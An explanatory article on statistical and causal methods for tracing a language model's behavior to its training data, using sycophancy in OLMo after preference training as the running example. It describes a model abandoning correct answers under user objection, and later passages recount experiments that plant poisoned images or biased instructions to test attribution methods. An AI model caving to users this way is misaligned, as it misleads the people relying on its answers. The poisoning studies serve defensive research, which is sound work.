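# Treatment-effect estimation for tracing changes in model behavior to training data

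## Training data as a treatment: the question and its terms

Training data attribution means estimating how training examples, or groups of them, changed what a trained model does. Developers of language models often discover an unwanted behavior in a finished model and need to know which data to fix. The direct test is to train the model again without the suspected data, which is expensive. Economists and epidemiologists have long faced a similar difficulty, because they often cannot run the experiment they would like. Statisticians have built methods for them that estimate the effect of a treatment, such as a drug or a job-training program, from records of what happened. Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models, with a change in the training data as the treatment and the model's behavior as the outcome.

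OLMo 3 7B is a language model whose developers released its training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive stages of training. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often the model gives up a correct answer when a user objects. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly, followed each with 11 different objections, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model admit its mistake, and counted the switches to a wrong answer. The rate was 12% before the stage known as preference training and 32% after it. A developer who wants to return the rate to 12% needs a method that identifies which of that stage's 260,000 examples raised it. Reading the examples does not help much, since Blank and colleagues found none in which a model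 caves in to a mistaken user.

### What the training stages do

Pre-training first teaches a language model to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Two further stages, which *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes as standard, then turn the model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses prompts paired with good responses and adjusts the model's parameters to make those responses more probable. Preference training uses preference pairs, each consisting of one prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected.

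Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method in the OLMo case, trains the model to make the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, with a built-in penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The model therefore learns from the difference between the two responses. A chosen response that would be harmless to imitate may still push the model in an odd direction when paired with a particular rejected response, so the pair's effect cannot be determined from the chosen response alone.

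The labels need not come from people. In 125,000 of the OLMo pairs, one large model wrote every chosen response and a much smaller model wrote every rejected one. In another 125,000, GPT-4.1 picked the winner and the loser from the outputs of a pool of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 pairs were multi-turn conversations.

Suppose the developer suspects a slice of the data, meaning a group of examples that share some property. Here the slice is the pairs whose chosen response validates the user more than the rejected response does. The suspicion is reasonable, because *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that preferred responses in three preference datasets are somewhat more validating on average, although ties are common and the size of the difference varies between datasets. This finding describes the data and does not show whether, or how much, training on such pairs changed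 the model.

The answer also depends on how the behavior is measured. Yang and colleagues tested the same two OLMo checkpoints with mathematical and medical questions, each followed by a series of four escalating rebuttals. The model abandoned correct answers 60.5% of the time after SFT and 63.8% after DPO, a rise of about 3 points, whereas Blank and colleagues found a rise of 20. Both groups may well be right about what they measured. "Which data made the model sycophantic?" therefore can't be answered until someone specifies the behavior metric, the number whose change the data are supposed to explain.

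### Potential outcomes and estimands

Statisticians state causal questions in terms of potential outcomes. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) traces the idea to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 work on randomized experiments and Donald Rubin's 1974 extension to studies without randomization. Each unit, meaning whatever may or may not receive the treatment, has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome it would have with the treatment, and Y(0) is the outcome it would have without it. The effect on that unit is Y(1) − Y(0).

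In the OLMo case, Y(1) is the sycophancy rate when preference training includes the validating slice, observed to be 32%. Y(0) is the rate the same training would have produced without the slice. If Y(0) were 26%, the slice would have added 6 points, but nobody has trained the model without the slice, so Y(0) is unknown. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) sets up the problem in the same way with a whole training stage as the treatment, and there too only one of the two outcomes ever occurs. The model from before DPO can't supply Y(0) for the slice because it was trained on no preference pairs at all, and Y(0) requires keeping all the pairs outside the slice.

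A method's estimand is the exact quantity it tries to estimate, and its estimator is the procedure it uses to do so. The effect of the slice in this particular training run is easily confused with a different estimand, the average effect E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the average over many units, such as runs that differ only in their random starting values and the order of their data. Differences between the models such runs produce are called seed noise. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, object to methods that average over runs because they describe a model architecture and not the specific model someone has trained. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes an opposing line of work that makes the whole spread of outcomes across runs part of what attribution should explain. A developer who must account for a released model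 needs the effect in that run, while a developer choosing data for the next model needs the average.

Both estimands need a single definition of "with the slice". A run could train on the slice once or three times, at the start or at the end, and the effect might differ. Wang and colleagues call the corresponding assumption consistency, meaning that the outcome observed under a treatment equals the potential outcome for that treatment. This presumes that the treatment does not have several unacknowledged versions.

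Three more terms describe what can go wrong when a developer compares units that had the treatment with units that did not.

- A confounder affects both which data a model received and how the model behaves. Model size is a likely one. Blank and colleagues observed that larger and more capable models are often more sycophantic, and a company may well reserve its richest data for its largest models.
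- Positivity is the condition that every kind of unit could have been treated and could have gone untreated. It fails if company policy puts the validating slice into every large model.
- Interference occurs when one unit's treatment affects another unit's outcome. The standard example is a vaccine, which also protects the neighbors of the person who receives it. In a language model all examples act on the same parameters, so training on one preference pair can change the model's response to the prompt in any other.

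Confounding and failures of positivity are familiar from medicine and economics, and a careful choice of comparisons can sometimes deal with them. Interference is harder to handle in training data because it is the norm. One training example could affect every answer the model gives, whereas vaccinating one person affects a limited number of neighbors.

### Removing, reweighting and replacing data

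A developer who asks what an example or a slice of training data "did" may mean any of three changes. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty et al., 2026) distinguishes them and warns that an estimate for one does not justify a conclusion about another.

Removal compares the trained model with one trained on everything except the example. The estimand is the difference in the behavior metric between these two models, averaged over training randomness.

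Reweighting makes the example count slightly more or slightly less in training, and the estimand is the slope of the metric with respect to the example's weight. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) sets out how this slope relates to removal. If training minimizes the average error over N examples, each example has weight 1/N, and lowering its weight by 1/N removes it. Influence functions estimate the effect of removal by measuring the slope at the current weight and extending it in a straight line to zero. This seems safe because the change in weight is so small, about 0.000004 with 260,000 preference pairs. For simple models with a single best solution, the result agrees well with actual retraining. Bae and colleagues found that it often agrees poorly for neural networks, and concluded that in such networks influence functions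 estimate a different quantity from the one users usually have in mind.

The two quantities can disagree even when both are computed accurately. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* with a simple classifier of clothing images, for which they could compute both. They ranked training examples by the effect of removing each one, and again by the effect of increasing each one's weight by various amounts. The rankings diverged as the size of the change grew, so an example can rank high on one and lower on the other.

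Replacement swaps a slice for other data, which is usually what a developer would do in practice. Its effect depends on both the data removed and the data added. Suppose the validating slice holds 60,000 of the 260,000 pairs. Deleting it shortens the training run, so a fall in sycophancy might reflect less preference training in general. This is a real possibility because Blank and colleagues found that the rate of sycophancy rises with the number of pairs. Replacing the slice with 60,000 pairs in which both responses validate the user equally keeps the length of training fixed and isolates the suspected property. Replacing it with 60,000 pairs about programming would estimate a different effect. Matlin and colleagues therefore count the replacement data and the computing budget as part of any causal claim.

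A developer also cannot calculate the effect of a slice by adding up the effects of its members. If two nearly identical pairs are each enough to teach the model a habit, removing only one changes nothing because the other remains. Each pair therefore has an individual effect of zero, even though removing both eliminates the habit. Similarly, a behavior could depend on thousands of similar pairs while each pair, tested individually, appears to have no effect.

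### Four candidates for the unit

A developer may have a lot of evidence or almost none, depending on what counts as a unit. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes many decisions in model development as treatments, and the unit differs from one decision to the next. For training data, there are four possible units.

| Unit | Treatment | Outcome | Number usually observed |
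|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | The run's data include the slice | Sycophancy rate of the finished model | One |
| Training example | The model trains on the example | Probability the model gives to that same example | Thousands to millions |
| Test prompt | A model trained on the slice answers the prompt | Whether the model drops its correct answer | Thousands, all answered by one model |
| Preference pair | An annotator sees these two responses and not others | Which response the annotator prefers | Hundreds of thousands |

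The training run is the natural unit for the developer's question, because each run includes or excludes the whole slice and the sycophancy rate is a property of the finished model. It is also the scarcest unit. Conveniently, separate runs rarely interfere with each other unless one model's outputs end up in another's training data.

When the unit is a single training example, data are plentiful. Lesci and colleagues used 14,300 sequences from the training data of Pythia, a family of open models, and 2,000 sequences that the models had not trained on. Their outcome was the probability that a model assigned to each sequence, which let them estimate how strongly the model had memorized its training data. But this outcome is measured on the training example itself, so a developer could learn exactly how well OLMo had memorized each of its 260,000 preference pairs and still not know which of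 them made it give in to users.

When the preference pair is the unit, the analysis concerns an earlier stage of the process. In Frauen and colleagues' formulation, the prompt is the context, the two responses are the treatment and the annotator's choice is the outcome. Such an analysis can show whether annotators are more likely to choose a more validating response, but a further step is needed to connect their choices to the model's behavior. The analysis is impossible for half of the OLMo pairs because a fixed rule marked the larger model's response as chosen, so no one made a choice that the responses could influence.

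Test prompts given to one model cannot be divided into treated and untreated groups, even though they provide the right outcome and there are thousands of them. Blank and colleagues had 11,000 combinations of question and objection for each checkpoint, but a single model answered all of them. That model was either trained on the slice or not, so every prompt received the same treatment.

The 11,000 answers give a precise measurement of one model. If they were independent of each other, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) on a rate of 32% would be about 0.4 percentage points. If the 11 answers to each question always agreed, there would in effect be only 1,000 answers, and the standard error would be about 1.5 points. More questions would reduce the standard error further, but we still could not tell from them what rate another run on the same data would have had, or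 what rate a run without the slice would have had. When the run is the unit, one trained model is a sample of one, however many prompts it answers. Similarly, if one school tries a new textbook, testing more of its pupils gives a better average for that school but does not add schools to the sample.

### A hundred fine-tuned models

Now suppose the developer has fine-tuned 100 models over several years, 50 large and 50 small. It included the validating slice in the data for 40 of the large models but only 10 of the small ones. Without the slice, the sycophancy rate is 30% for large models and 10% for small ones. The slice adds 5 percentage points for either size. These numbers are invented and, for now, contain no seed noise.

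| Models | With the slice | Without the slice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 40 models, 35% | 10 models, 30% | 5 points |
| Small | 10 models, 15% | 40 models, 10% | 5 points |
| All | 50 models, 31% | 50 models, 14% | 17 points |

In the raw comparison, the sycophancy rate is 31% with the slice and 14% without it. This 17-point gap is more than three times the true effect of 5 points. The other 12 points come from model size. Large models make up 80% of the group with the slice and 20% of the group without it, and their sycophancy rate is 20 points higher even without the slice. The 60-point difference in the share of large models therefore adds 12 points to the gap (0.6 × 20).

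The remedy is to compare like with like. Within each size the difference is 5 points, and averaging the two differences according to the share of each size among all 100 models gives ½ × 5 + ½ × 5 = 5. Wang and colleagues write this procedure, known as standardization, in general form:

average effect = E_L{ E(Y | A = 1, L) − E(Y | A = 0, L) }

Here Y is the outcome, A indicates whether the unit had the treatment, and L is the confounder, in this case size. The inner difference compares treated with untreated units at the same value of L, and the outer average is taken over the values of L in the whole population.

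Confounding can also reverse the sign of an estimated effect. If the company had given the slice to 10 large and 40 small models, the raw averages would be 19% with the slice and 26% without it. The slice would appear to reduce sycophancy by 7 points even though it raises it by 5. Frauen and colleagues give a similar example from systems that route each query to one of several models. When the harder queries go to the larger model, it can look worse than the smaller one in the logged results.

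If the effect differed by model size, the developer would also have to specify which models to average over. If the slice added 8 points in large models and 2 in small ones, the average effect over all 100 models would still be 5 points, but the average over the 50 that had the slice would be 6.8, because 40 of those are large. Both averages are correct, but they are values of different estimands.

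Seed noise would make these figures less precise but still usable. Suppose it has a standard deviation of 3 points among models with the same size and data. The within-size estimate from all 100 models would then have a standard error of 0.75 points, small enough to detect an effect of 5 points. A comparison of two models of the same size, one with the slice and one without, would have a standard error of 4.2 points.

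The within-size comparison gives the right answer only if size is the sole confounder, or if the developer has recorded the others and adjusts for them too. If the teams that used the validating slice also chose a more flattering SFT dataset, the 5 points would mix two effects, and the table would not show this. Assigning the slice at random avoids this problem, which is why experiments that retrain models on random subsets of the data are attractive. Positivity matters just as much. If all 50 large models had received the slice and none of the small ones had, the company would see 35% against 10%, but it could not tell how much of the 25-point difference was due to size because it would have no large model without the slice and no small model with it.

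## Retraining models on randomly chosen data

The company with a hundred fine-tuned models chose which runs received the validating slice, and its choices were tied to model size. Suppose that the developer instead tosses a coin before each new run and includes the slice only on heads. The toss has no connection with the model's size, the SFT dataset or anything else about the run, including things nobody recorded. Runs with and without the slice are then alike on average in every other respect. In symbols, A is independent of Y(0) and Y(1), so

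E(Y | A = 1) − E(Y | A = 0) = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

and a plain difference between two averages estimates the average effect without any adjustment. Positivity holds too, because every run could have gone either way. Interference between examples causes no bias here, since the unit is the whole run and whatever the examples do to one another happens inside it.

The same idea works for many slices at once. The developer divides the 260,000 preference pairs into, say, 20 slices and tosses a separate coin for each slice before each run. Every run starts from the same SFT checkpoint, trains on the slices that came up heads, and ends with a measurement of the sycophancy rate. A regression then relates the rates to the coin tosses:

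Y_r = b_0 + b_1·A_r1 + … + b_20·A_r20 + e_r

Here Y_r is the rate in run r, A_rj is 1 if that run included slice j and 0 otherwise, and b_j is the estimated effect of slice j. The remainder e_r includes seed noise and any difference between the slices' joint effect and the sum of their separate effects. Each run includes about ten slices and leaves out about ten, so it provides evidence on all 20. The developer can also reuse the trained models for another behavior metric, which requires only further testing.

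### From single examples to random subsets

Leave-one-out retraining directly measures the effect of removing a training example by retraining the model without it. Feldman and Zhang (2020) show in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that this is impractical for large datasets, because estimating the effect of each of n examples with a target standard deviation of σ takes on the order of n/σ² training runs. For 50,000 images and a σ of 0.1 on the probability of a correct answer, that is about five million runs.

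They instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data. For each training image, they compared the accuracy of models trained with it and models trained without it. Every model is used in the comparison for every image, so the number of runs depends on σ rather than n. They trained 4,000 models each for the image collections MNIST and CIFAR-100, and 2,000 for the much larger ImageNet. By their formula, 4,000 runs keep the standard deviation of every estimate below about 0.035. Using more than 70% of the data would have brought the estimates closer to the effect of removing an image from the full dataset, but it would have left fewer models trained without any given image.

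Feldman and Zhang found that a single training example can strongly affect a model's accuracy on a particular test example. In ImageNet, they identified 1,641 pairs of a training image and a test image in which including the training image raised accuracy on the test image by an estimated 15 percentage points or more. These pairs involved about 3% of the test images, most of which depended strongly on just one training image.

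Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, turned the comparison into a regression like the one above, with one coefficient per training image. A datamodel is the equation fitted for one test image, and it predicts a model's output on that image from which training images the model was trained on. The output was the margin, which is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images, they trained 300,000 models on random halves of the data, plus others on subsets of different sizes. Each model took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor, so a machine with eight processors could train all 300,000 in about a week. If one preference-training run occupied the same machine for a day, 300,000 runs would take over 800 years.

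Adding up separate contributions predicted the margins very well, although it is a crude description of how a neural network learns. Ilyas and colleagues tested the predictions on random halves that they had not used in the fitting. When they averaged the actual margins over 100 models per subset, the correlation between predicted and actual margins exceeded 0.99. They also removed chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images from the full dataset, which is closer to what a developer wants to do. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in the margin was then 0.96 for CIFAR-10 and 0.90 for a set of satellite images. However, these are effects on an image classifier's answer to one image at a time, whereas a sycophancy rate averages over thousands of answers.

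### Fewer runs through sparse regression

An ordinary regression with 50,000 coefficients has no unique solution unless there are at least that many runs. Both the datamodels and the later average marginal effect therefore rely on LASSO, a form of regression that minimizes

Σ_r (Y_r − predicted Y_r)² + λ·Σ_i |b_i|

The second term adds a penalty for every coefficient that differs from zero, and a larger λ increases the penalty, so most coefficients end up at exactly zero. If only a few examples matter, this concentrates the evidence on them, much as a laboratory can find a few infected people by testing mixed blood samples instead of testing everyone separately. Ilyas and colleagues found that 10,000 models with a well-chosen λ gave better predictions than 300,000 models with no penalty.

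Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* that if k of the N examples have an effect, the number of training runs needs to grow only in proportion to k·log N. They tested the method by planting poisoned images, which carry a small mark and a false label so that the trained model misclassifies any image with that mark. With 50 poisoned images among 50,000, they trained about 12,500 models from scratch. The method found 54% of the poisoned images, and 97% of the images it flagged were poisoned. The researchers set the number of runs knowing that there were 50 poisoned images, which an investigator would not know.

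The method also has to guard against chance findings. If none of 260,000 preference pairs had an effect, about 12,000 of the estimates would still lie more than two standard errors from zero. Lin and colleagues added a dummy variable for each example, drawn at random in the same way but with no influence on training. The dummies' coefficients show how large a coefficient can get by chance, and the method flags only examples whose coefficients are clearly larger.

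Sparsity is a reasonable assumption for planted poison, but it may fail for sycophancy because many pairs could each contribute a little. If 10,000 of the 260,000 pairs mattered, k·log₂ N would already be 180,000, and in the poisoning tests the researchers multiplied k·log₂ N by between 8 and 48.

Grouping the data helps more. Lin and colleagues divided 1.2 million ImageNet images into 5,025 groups by web address and poisoned five of the groups. Using about 740 runs, they found 78% of the poisoned groups with no false alarms. Each run took little compute because it continued training the finished model on a subset of the data. However, this changes the treatment, because every model has already been trained on all the data. A developer who chooses 20 slices in advance has few enough coefficients to do without LASSO.

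### How the inclusion rate changes the estimand

The inclusion rate, the probability that a run's data include a given example, partly determines which effect the experiment estimates. In their CIFAR-10 poisoning test, Lin and colleagues could discard up to half the training data at random without changing the poisoned prediction, so removing any one image from the full dataset had almost no effect. The prediction changed only when the subset shrank to somewhere between 50% and 10% of the data, and in that range adding one poisoned image could change the prediction.

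They therefore defined the average marginal effect of example i as

AME_i = E[U(S + i) − U(S)]

where U is the measured behavior and S is a random subset of the other examples. To draw S, one first draws an inclusion rate p from a chosen distribution and then includes each of the other examples with probability p. The average thus covers small subsets as well as large ones.

The effect of a training example can depend heavily on p, the probability of including each example. In a hypothetical case, ten preference pairs can produce a habit, and the effect of a pair is the probability that adding it makes the habit appear. If any one pair is enough, a pair matters only when the other nine are absent, which has probability (1 − p)⁹. If all ten are necessary, a pair matters only when the other nine are present, which has probability p⁹.

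| Inclusion rate of the other pairs | Effect of one pair if any one is enough | Effect of one pair if all ten are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (leave-one-out) | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | almost 0 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 10% | 0.39 | almost 0 |
| Drawn evenly between 0% and 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Leave-one-out retraining would miss the redundant pairs, and an experiment at 50% would miss the habit in both cases unless it treated the ten pairs as one slice. Ilyas and colleagues found a milder version of this with images. Models trained on small random subsets revealed the influence of large groups of similar images, while models trained on large subsets were better for identifying the few images on which an unusual test case depended.

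The last row of the table is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. It averages a player's contribution over groups of every size, weighting each size equally. Lin and colleagues proved that the average marginal effect equals the Shapley value when p is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, because every subset size is then equally likely. The ten Shapley values here are 0.1 each and add up to 1, the total effect, whereas the ten effects measured with p fixed at 50% add up to only 0.02. In practice, the researchers excluded values of p near 0 and 1 because their regression weights an included example by 1/p and an excluded one by 1/(1 − p), which grow without limit as p approaches 0 and 1 respectively.

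A fair division of credit may be useful for paying data suppliers, but it does not predict the effect of deleting a slice. Repairing OLMo requires knowing the slice's effect with all the other data in place. Randomizing all 20 slices at 50% would instead measure its effect in datasets of about 130,000 pairs, and the sycophancy rate rises with the number of pairs. For one suspected slice, it is better to keep the other pairs in every run and use a coin flip to include either the slice or an equal number of neutral replacements.

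### How many runs an effect requires

Suppose that half of R runs include the slice and that seed noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. Each of the two averages has a variance of 2²/(R/2), so the standard error of their difference is

√(4/(R/2) + 4/(R/2)) = 4/√R

Sixteen runs give a standard error of 1 point, enough to establish a slice effect of 5 points. An effect of 0.1 points would be large for a single preference pair, but for it to equal two standard errors, the standard error must be 0.05 points, which takes (4/0.05)² = 6,400 runs. Even then, the estimate would fall below two standard errors half the time by chance, and raising the probability of detection to 80% would take about 12,500 runs. If 90% of the runs include the slice instead of half, the developer needs 2.8 times as many runs for the same precision.

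Researchers seldom find out whether 2 points is a realistic figure. Fine-tuning is expensive, so comparisons across several seeds are rare, according to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025). In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in the seed had a standard deviation of 4.4 points in their average score, which was more than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that the researchers tried. Because there were only three runs, the 95% interval for the standard deviation is wide, from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

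| Size of the effect | Runs to reach two standard errors, seed noise of 2 points | Same, seed noise of 4.4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 16 | 78 |
| 1 point | 64 | 310 |
| 0.5 points | 256 | 1,240 |
| 0.1 points | 6,400 | 31,000 |

Seed noise also depends on the behavior metric. In the same three runs, the model's written reasoning stayed entirely in Greek, as intended, but the model gave no answer line on between 3% and 41% of questions, depending on the run. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports a harmfulness score of either 0.73 or 0.82 for a small Llama model, depending on the seed, though random sampling of the model's answers contributed to the gap. A developer should therefore run the unchanged recipe several times and measure the behavior being studied before deciding how many runs the experiment needs.

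With a fixed number of training runs, the developer could repeat each random subset with several seeds or draw a new subset for every run. New subsets are better for estimating effects, because seed noise averages out across runs and each new subset adds evidence about the data. Repeated seeds are useful for checking an attribution method's predictions against actual retraining. The usual check is a correlation across subsets called the linear datamodeling score, and seed noise pulls it toward zero. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) reports that the ratio of the variance due to seeds to the variance due to the choice of subset was 3.43 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, 0.39 for the language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-answering task.

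For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the seed typically changed the output more than the choice of training data did. With the usual five seeds per subset, even a perfect attribution method would reach a correlation of only about 0.77. Vary and colleagues estimated the noise from two seeds per subset and corrected for it. This reproduced the five-seed score equally accurately with two to five times fewer retrainings.

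### Seed noise as part of the outcome

The methods discussed so far average out seed noise. *MAGIC* (2025) removes it by holding the random choices of training fixed, so that only changes in the data's weights can alter the output. It therefore estimates the effect in one particular training run.

Other researchers keep the randomness in training and study how the data change the whole distribution of results. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) proposed treating attribution scores as distributions. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines the influence of an example as the difference between the distribution of outcomes over runs that include it and the distribution over runs that do not. One can measure that difference by the change in mean, the change in variance or the Wasserstein distance,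 which reflects how far one distribution would have to move to match the other.

These measures can pick out different examples. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one data point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. They also predicted which training images to remove to make a handwritten-digit classifier's results less variable, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

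Variation between runs matters to a developer who will release only one model. For example, every run without a particular slice of data might have a sycophancy rate of 26%, while nine in ten runs with the slice have a rate of 24% and the tenth has 44%. The average is 26% in both cases, so the average effect is zero, but the slice creates a one-in-ten chance of a very sycophantic model. A comparison of means would miss this risk no matter how many runs it included.

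Mlodozeniec and colleagues also defend leave-one-out effects against the criticism that attribution methods fail to predict them. Removing one example from a large dataset changes the distribution of outcomes very little, so detecting the change takes many runs. A poor match between a method's predictions and a handful of retrained models may therefore reflect noise in the retraining rather than an error in the method. The 6,400-run calculation supports this argument, but it also means that checking such a prediction takes a lot of compute.

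*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya et al., 2025) treats influence as a statistical testing problem, measuring how easily one could tell from the result of a run whether the training data included a given example. To illustrate why examples are hard to rank, the paper compares two. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point but only in one run out of ten. The mean effects are equal, but someone who will retrain once should remove the first, whereas someone who will train many models and keep the best should remove the second.

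Panda and colleagues argue that training consists of so many small steps that the comparison usually reduces to two bell curves of equal width, described by a single number μ, the distance between the curves in standard deviations. If a slice adds 5 points and seed noise is 2 points, μ is 2.5 and a single run gives a good indication of whether the slice was present. If a pair adds 0.1 points with the same noise, μ is 0.05 and a single run gives almost no indication of whether the pair was present.

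Estimating μ directly from its definition would take hundreds of retrainings, so their algorithm, f-INE, uses a single run. At many points in training, it takes batches with and without the suspected examples and measures how closely the update each batch would cause aligns with the update that would change the behavior. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B after adding 50 instructions with answers biased against Joe Biden to a fine-tuning set. When f-INE ranked all the examples by influence, the top 20% contained more than 60% of the biased ones, compared with 44% for LESS, a method that averages similar measurements. f-INE's scores also varied 64% less across three seeds.

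The biased instructions are a useful test because the researchers knew where they were. But the model in that single run trained on all the data, so the algorithm had no results from a model trained without the suspected examples. It compares possible training steps within that run, and treating the result as the effect of removing examples relies on the theory that links single steps to whole runs. Stable scores don't prove that a method is accurate either, since it can repeat the same error with every seed.

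### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

Random retraining would be more practical with small models if they responded to changes in data as large ones do. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this by training language models of 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten datasets, such as Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. They then measured each model's loss, or average prediction error, on six test sets and checked whether the datasets that gave small models a low loss did the same for large ones.

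The small models' losses mostly tracked those of the large models. Models with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less compute than the largest, accounted for 65% to 99% of the variation in the large models' losses, depending on the test set. This held even on some tasks where the small models answered no better than chance. The smallest models, trained with 370 times less compute, tracked the large ones poorly on two question-answering sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA. Khaddaj and colleagues also computed attribution scores from small image classifiers and used them to predict the outputs of the largest one. On ImageNet, the linear datamodeling score fell only from 0.21, already a low score, to 0.19 with classifiers up to 1,000 times smaller.

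Training settings can change the result of such comparisons. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a web dataset, one with stricter removal of duplicates. Slightly increasing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, reversed their ranking. They argue that with tiny steps, the ranking depends on how well the training data's gradient (the direction in which the data push the parameters) aligns with the direction that improves the test result. With larger steps, the curvature of the loss also matters and can outweigh the alignment. When they used a very small learning rate, the small model's ranking of 23 datasets correlated above 0.95 with the ranking from a billion-parameter model tuned separately for each dataset.

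If a small run took a 175th of the computing of a large one, 16 small runs would take less than a tenth of the computing of one large run. The 6,400 runs needed for a 0.1-point effect would still take as much as 37 large ones. Relying on small models is also riskier for sycophancy than for prediction error. Both groups compared whole pre-training datasets by loss and standard benchmarks, and neither removed a slice of preference data or measured whether a model gives in to a user. Larger models are often more sycophantic, so a small model may barely show the behavior the developer wants to trace. To test whether a slice's effect carries over, the developer could train a few pairs of full-size models, with and without the slice identified using the small models.

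## Influence functions and other gradient estimates

Retraining on random subsets takes thousands of runs to detect the effect of a single preference pair. An influence function estimates that effect from one trained model by calculating how much the model's behavior would change with a small change in the pair's training weight. Frank Hampel introduced the idea in robust statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to machine learning in 2017. Double machine learning uses a related tool, the efficient influence function, to build estimators of average effects.

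### Deriving the formula

Suppose training finds the parameters θ* that minimize the average loss over N examples:

J(θ) = (1/N)·Σ_i L(z_i, θ)

Now give one example z an extra weight ε, so that training minimizes J(θ) + ε·L(z, θ), and call the new optimum θ(ε). Setting ε to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to −1/N removes z. At a smooth minimum the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, is zero:

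∇J(θ(ε)) + ε·∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

This equation holds for every ε near zero, so the derivative of its left side with respect to ε must also be zero. At ε = 0 that derivative gives

H·(dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹·∇L(z, θ*)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A gradient of a given size moves the parameters a long way in flat directions but very little in sharply curved ones, where a larger move would quickly raise the loss on the other examples.

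A developer cares about a behavior metric m rather than billions of parameters. The chain rule converts one into the other by multiplying the parameter change by the gradient of m. With ε = −1/N, the predicted effect of removing z is

m without z − m with z ≈ (1/N)·∇m(θ*)ᵀ·H⁻¹·∇L(z, θ*)

The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 gives a simple test of the formula. A model with a single parameter θ and the loss ½(x − θ)² has its optimum at the mean, which is 4. At x = 10 the gradient is 4 − 10 = −6, and H is 1, so the formula predicts that removing 10 shifts the mean by ¼ × (−6) = −1.5. The true shift is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. The two differ because the exact change for any ε is 6ε/(1 + ε), and the formula keeps only the linear part, 6ε. The error is 25% with four numbers and would be about 0.0004% with 260,000.

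### The influence of one preference pair

For a preference pair, L is the DPO loss. Write x for the prompt, y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one. Then

L = −log σ(M), where M = β·[log(π(y_c|x)/π₀(y_c|x)) − log(π(y_r|x)/π₀(y_r|x))]

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β is a constant that sets how tightly training holds the model to its starting point. M measures how far the model has moved toward the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The function σ(M) = 1/(1 + e^(−M)) turns M into a number between 0 and 1. Taking the gradient and inserting it into the formula gives the predicted effect of removing the pair:

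−(β·σ(−M)/N)·∇mᵀ·H⁻¹·[∇log π(y_c|x) − ∇log π(y_r|x)]

The bracket contains the difference between two gradients, so anything the two responses share cancels out. This is why a harmless chosen response can still push the model in an odd direction. The factor σ(−M) is 0.5 for every pair when DPO begins and falls to about 0.05 once M reaches 3, so a pair with a large M under the finished model tends to get a low score, even if it had a strong effect early in training.

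The metric also needs a usable gradient. A sycophancy rate counts how often the model switches its answer, and a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves that count the same, so the gradient is usually zero. The developer can use a smooth substitute, such as the average log-probability of the wrong answer minus that of the correct answer after a user objects. However, a pair could raise this substitute without changing any answers.

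The calculation needs no comparison group. Medical researchers compare treated and untreated patients because nobody can write down the equations by which a drug changes a body, but the developer wrote the equations by which data change the model and can work out the effect of altering one weight while everything else stays as it was. The company's past habits in choosing data therefore cannot confound the estimate. Positivity is not required either, since the formula gives an answer even if every model the company ever trained used the pair. The formula uses H to account for the other examples' response to the change, which would count as interference in a comparison between examples. However, the estimate's accuracy depends on how accurately the mathematics describes training, and a standard error over test prompts will not reveal a mistake in that description.

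### What the estimate tracks in a neural network

The derivation assumes that training has one best solution and reaches it, but neither assumption holds for language models. Many parameter settings fit the data about equally well, so the loss is flat in some directions and H may have no inverse. Developers also tend to stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. The usual remedy is to replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, an approximation that has no negative curvature, and to apply damping, which adds a small positive number λ to the curvature in every direction.

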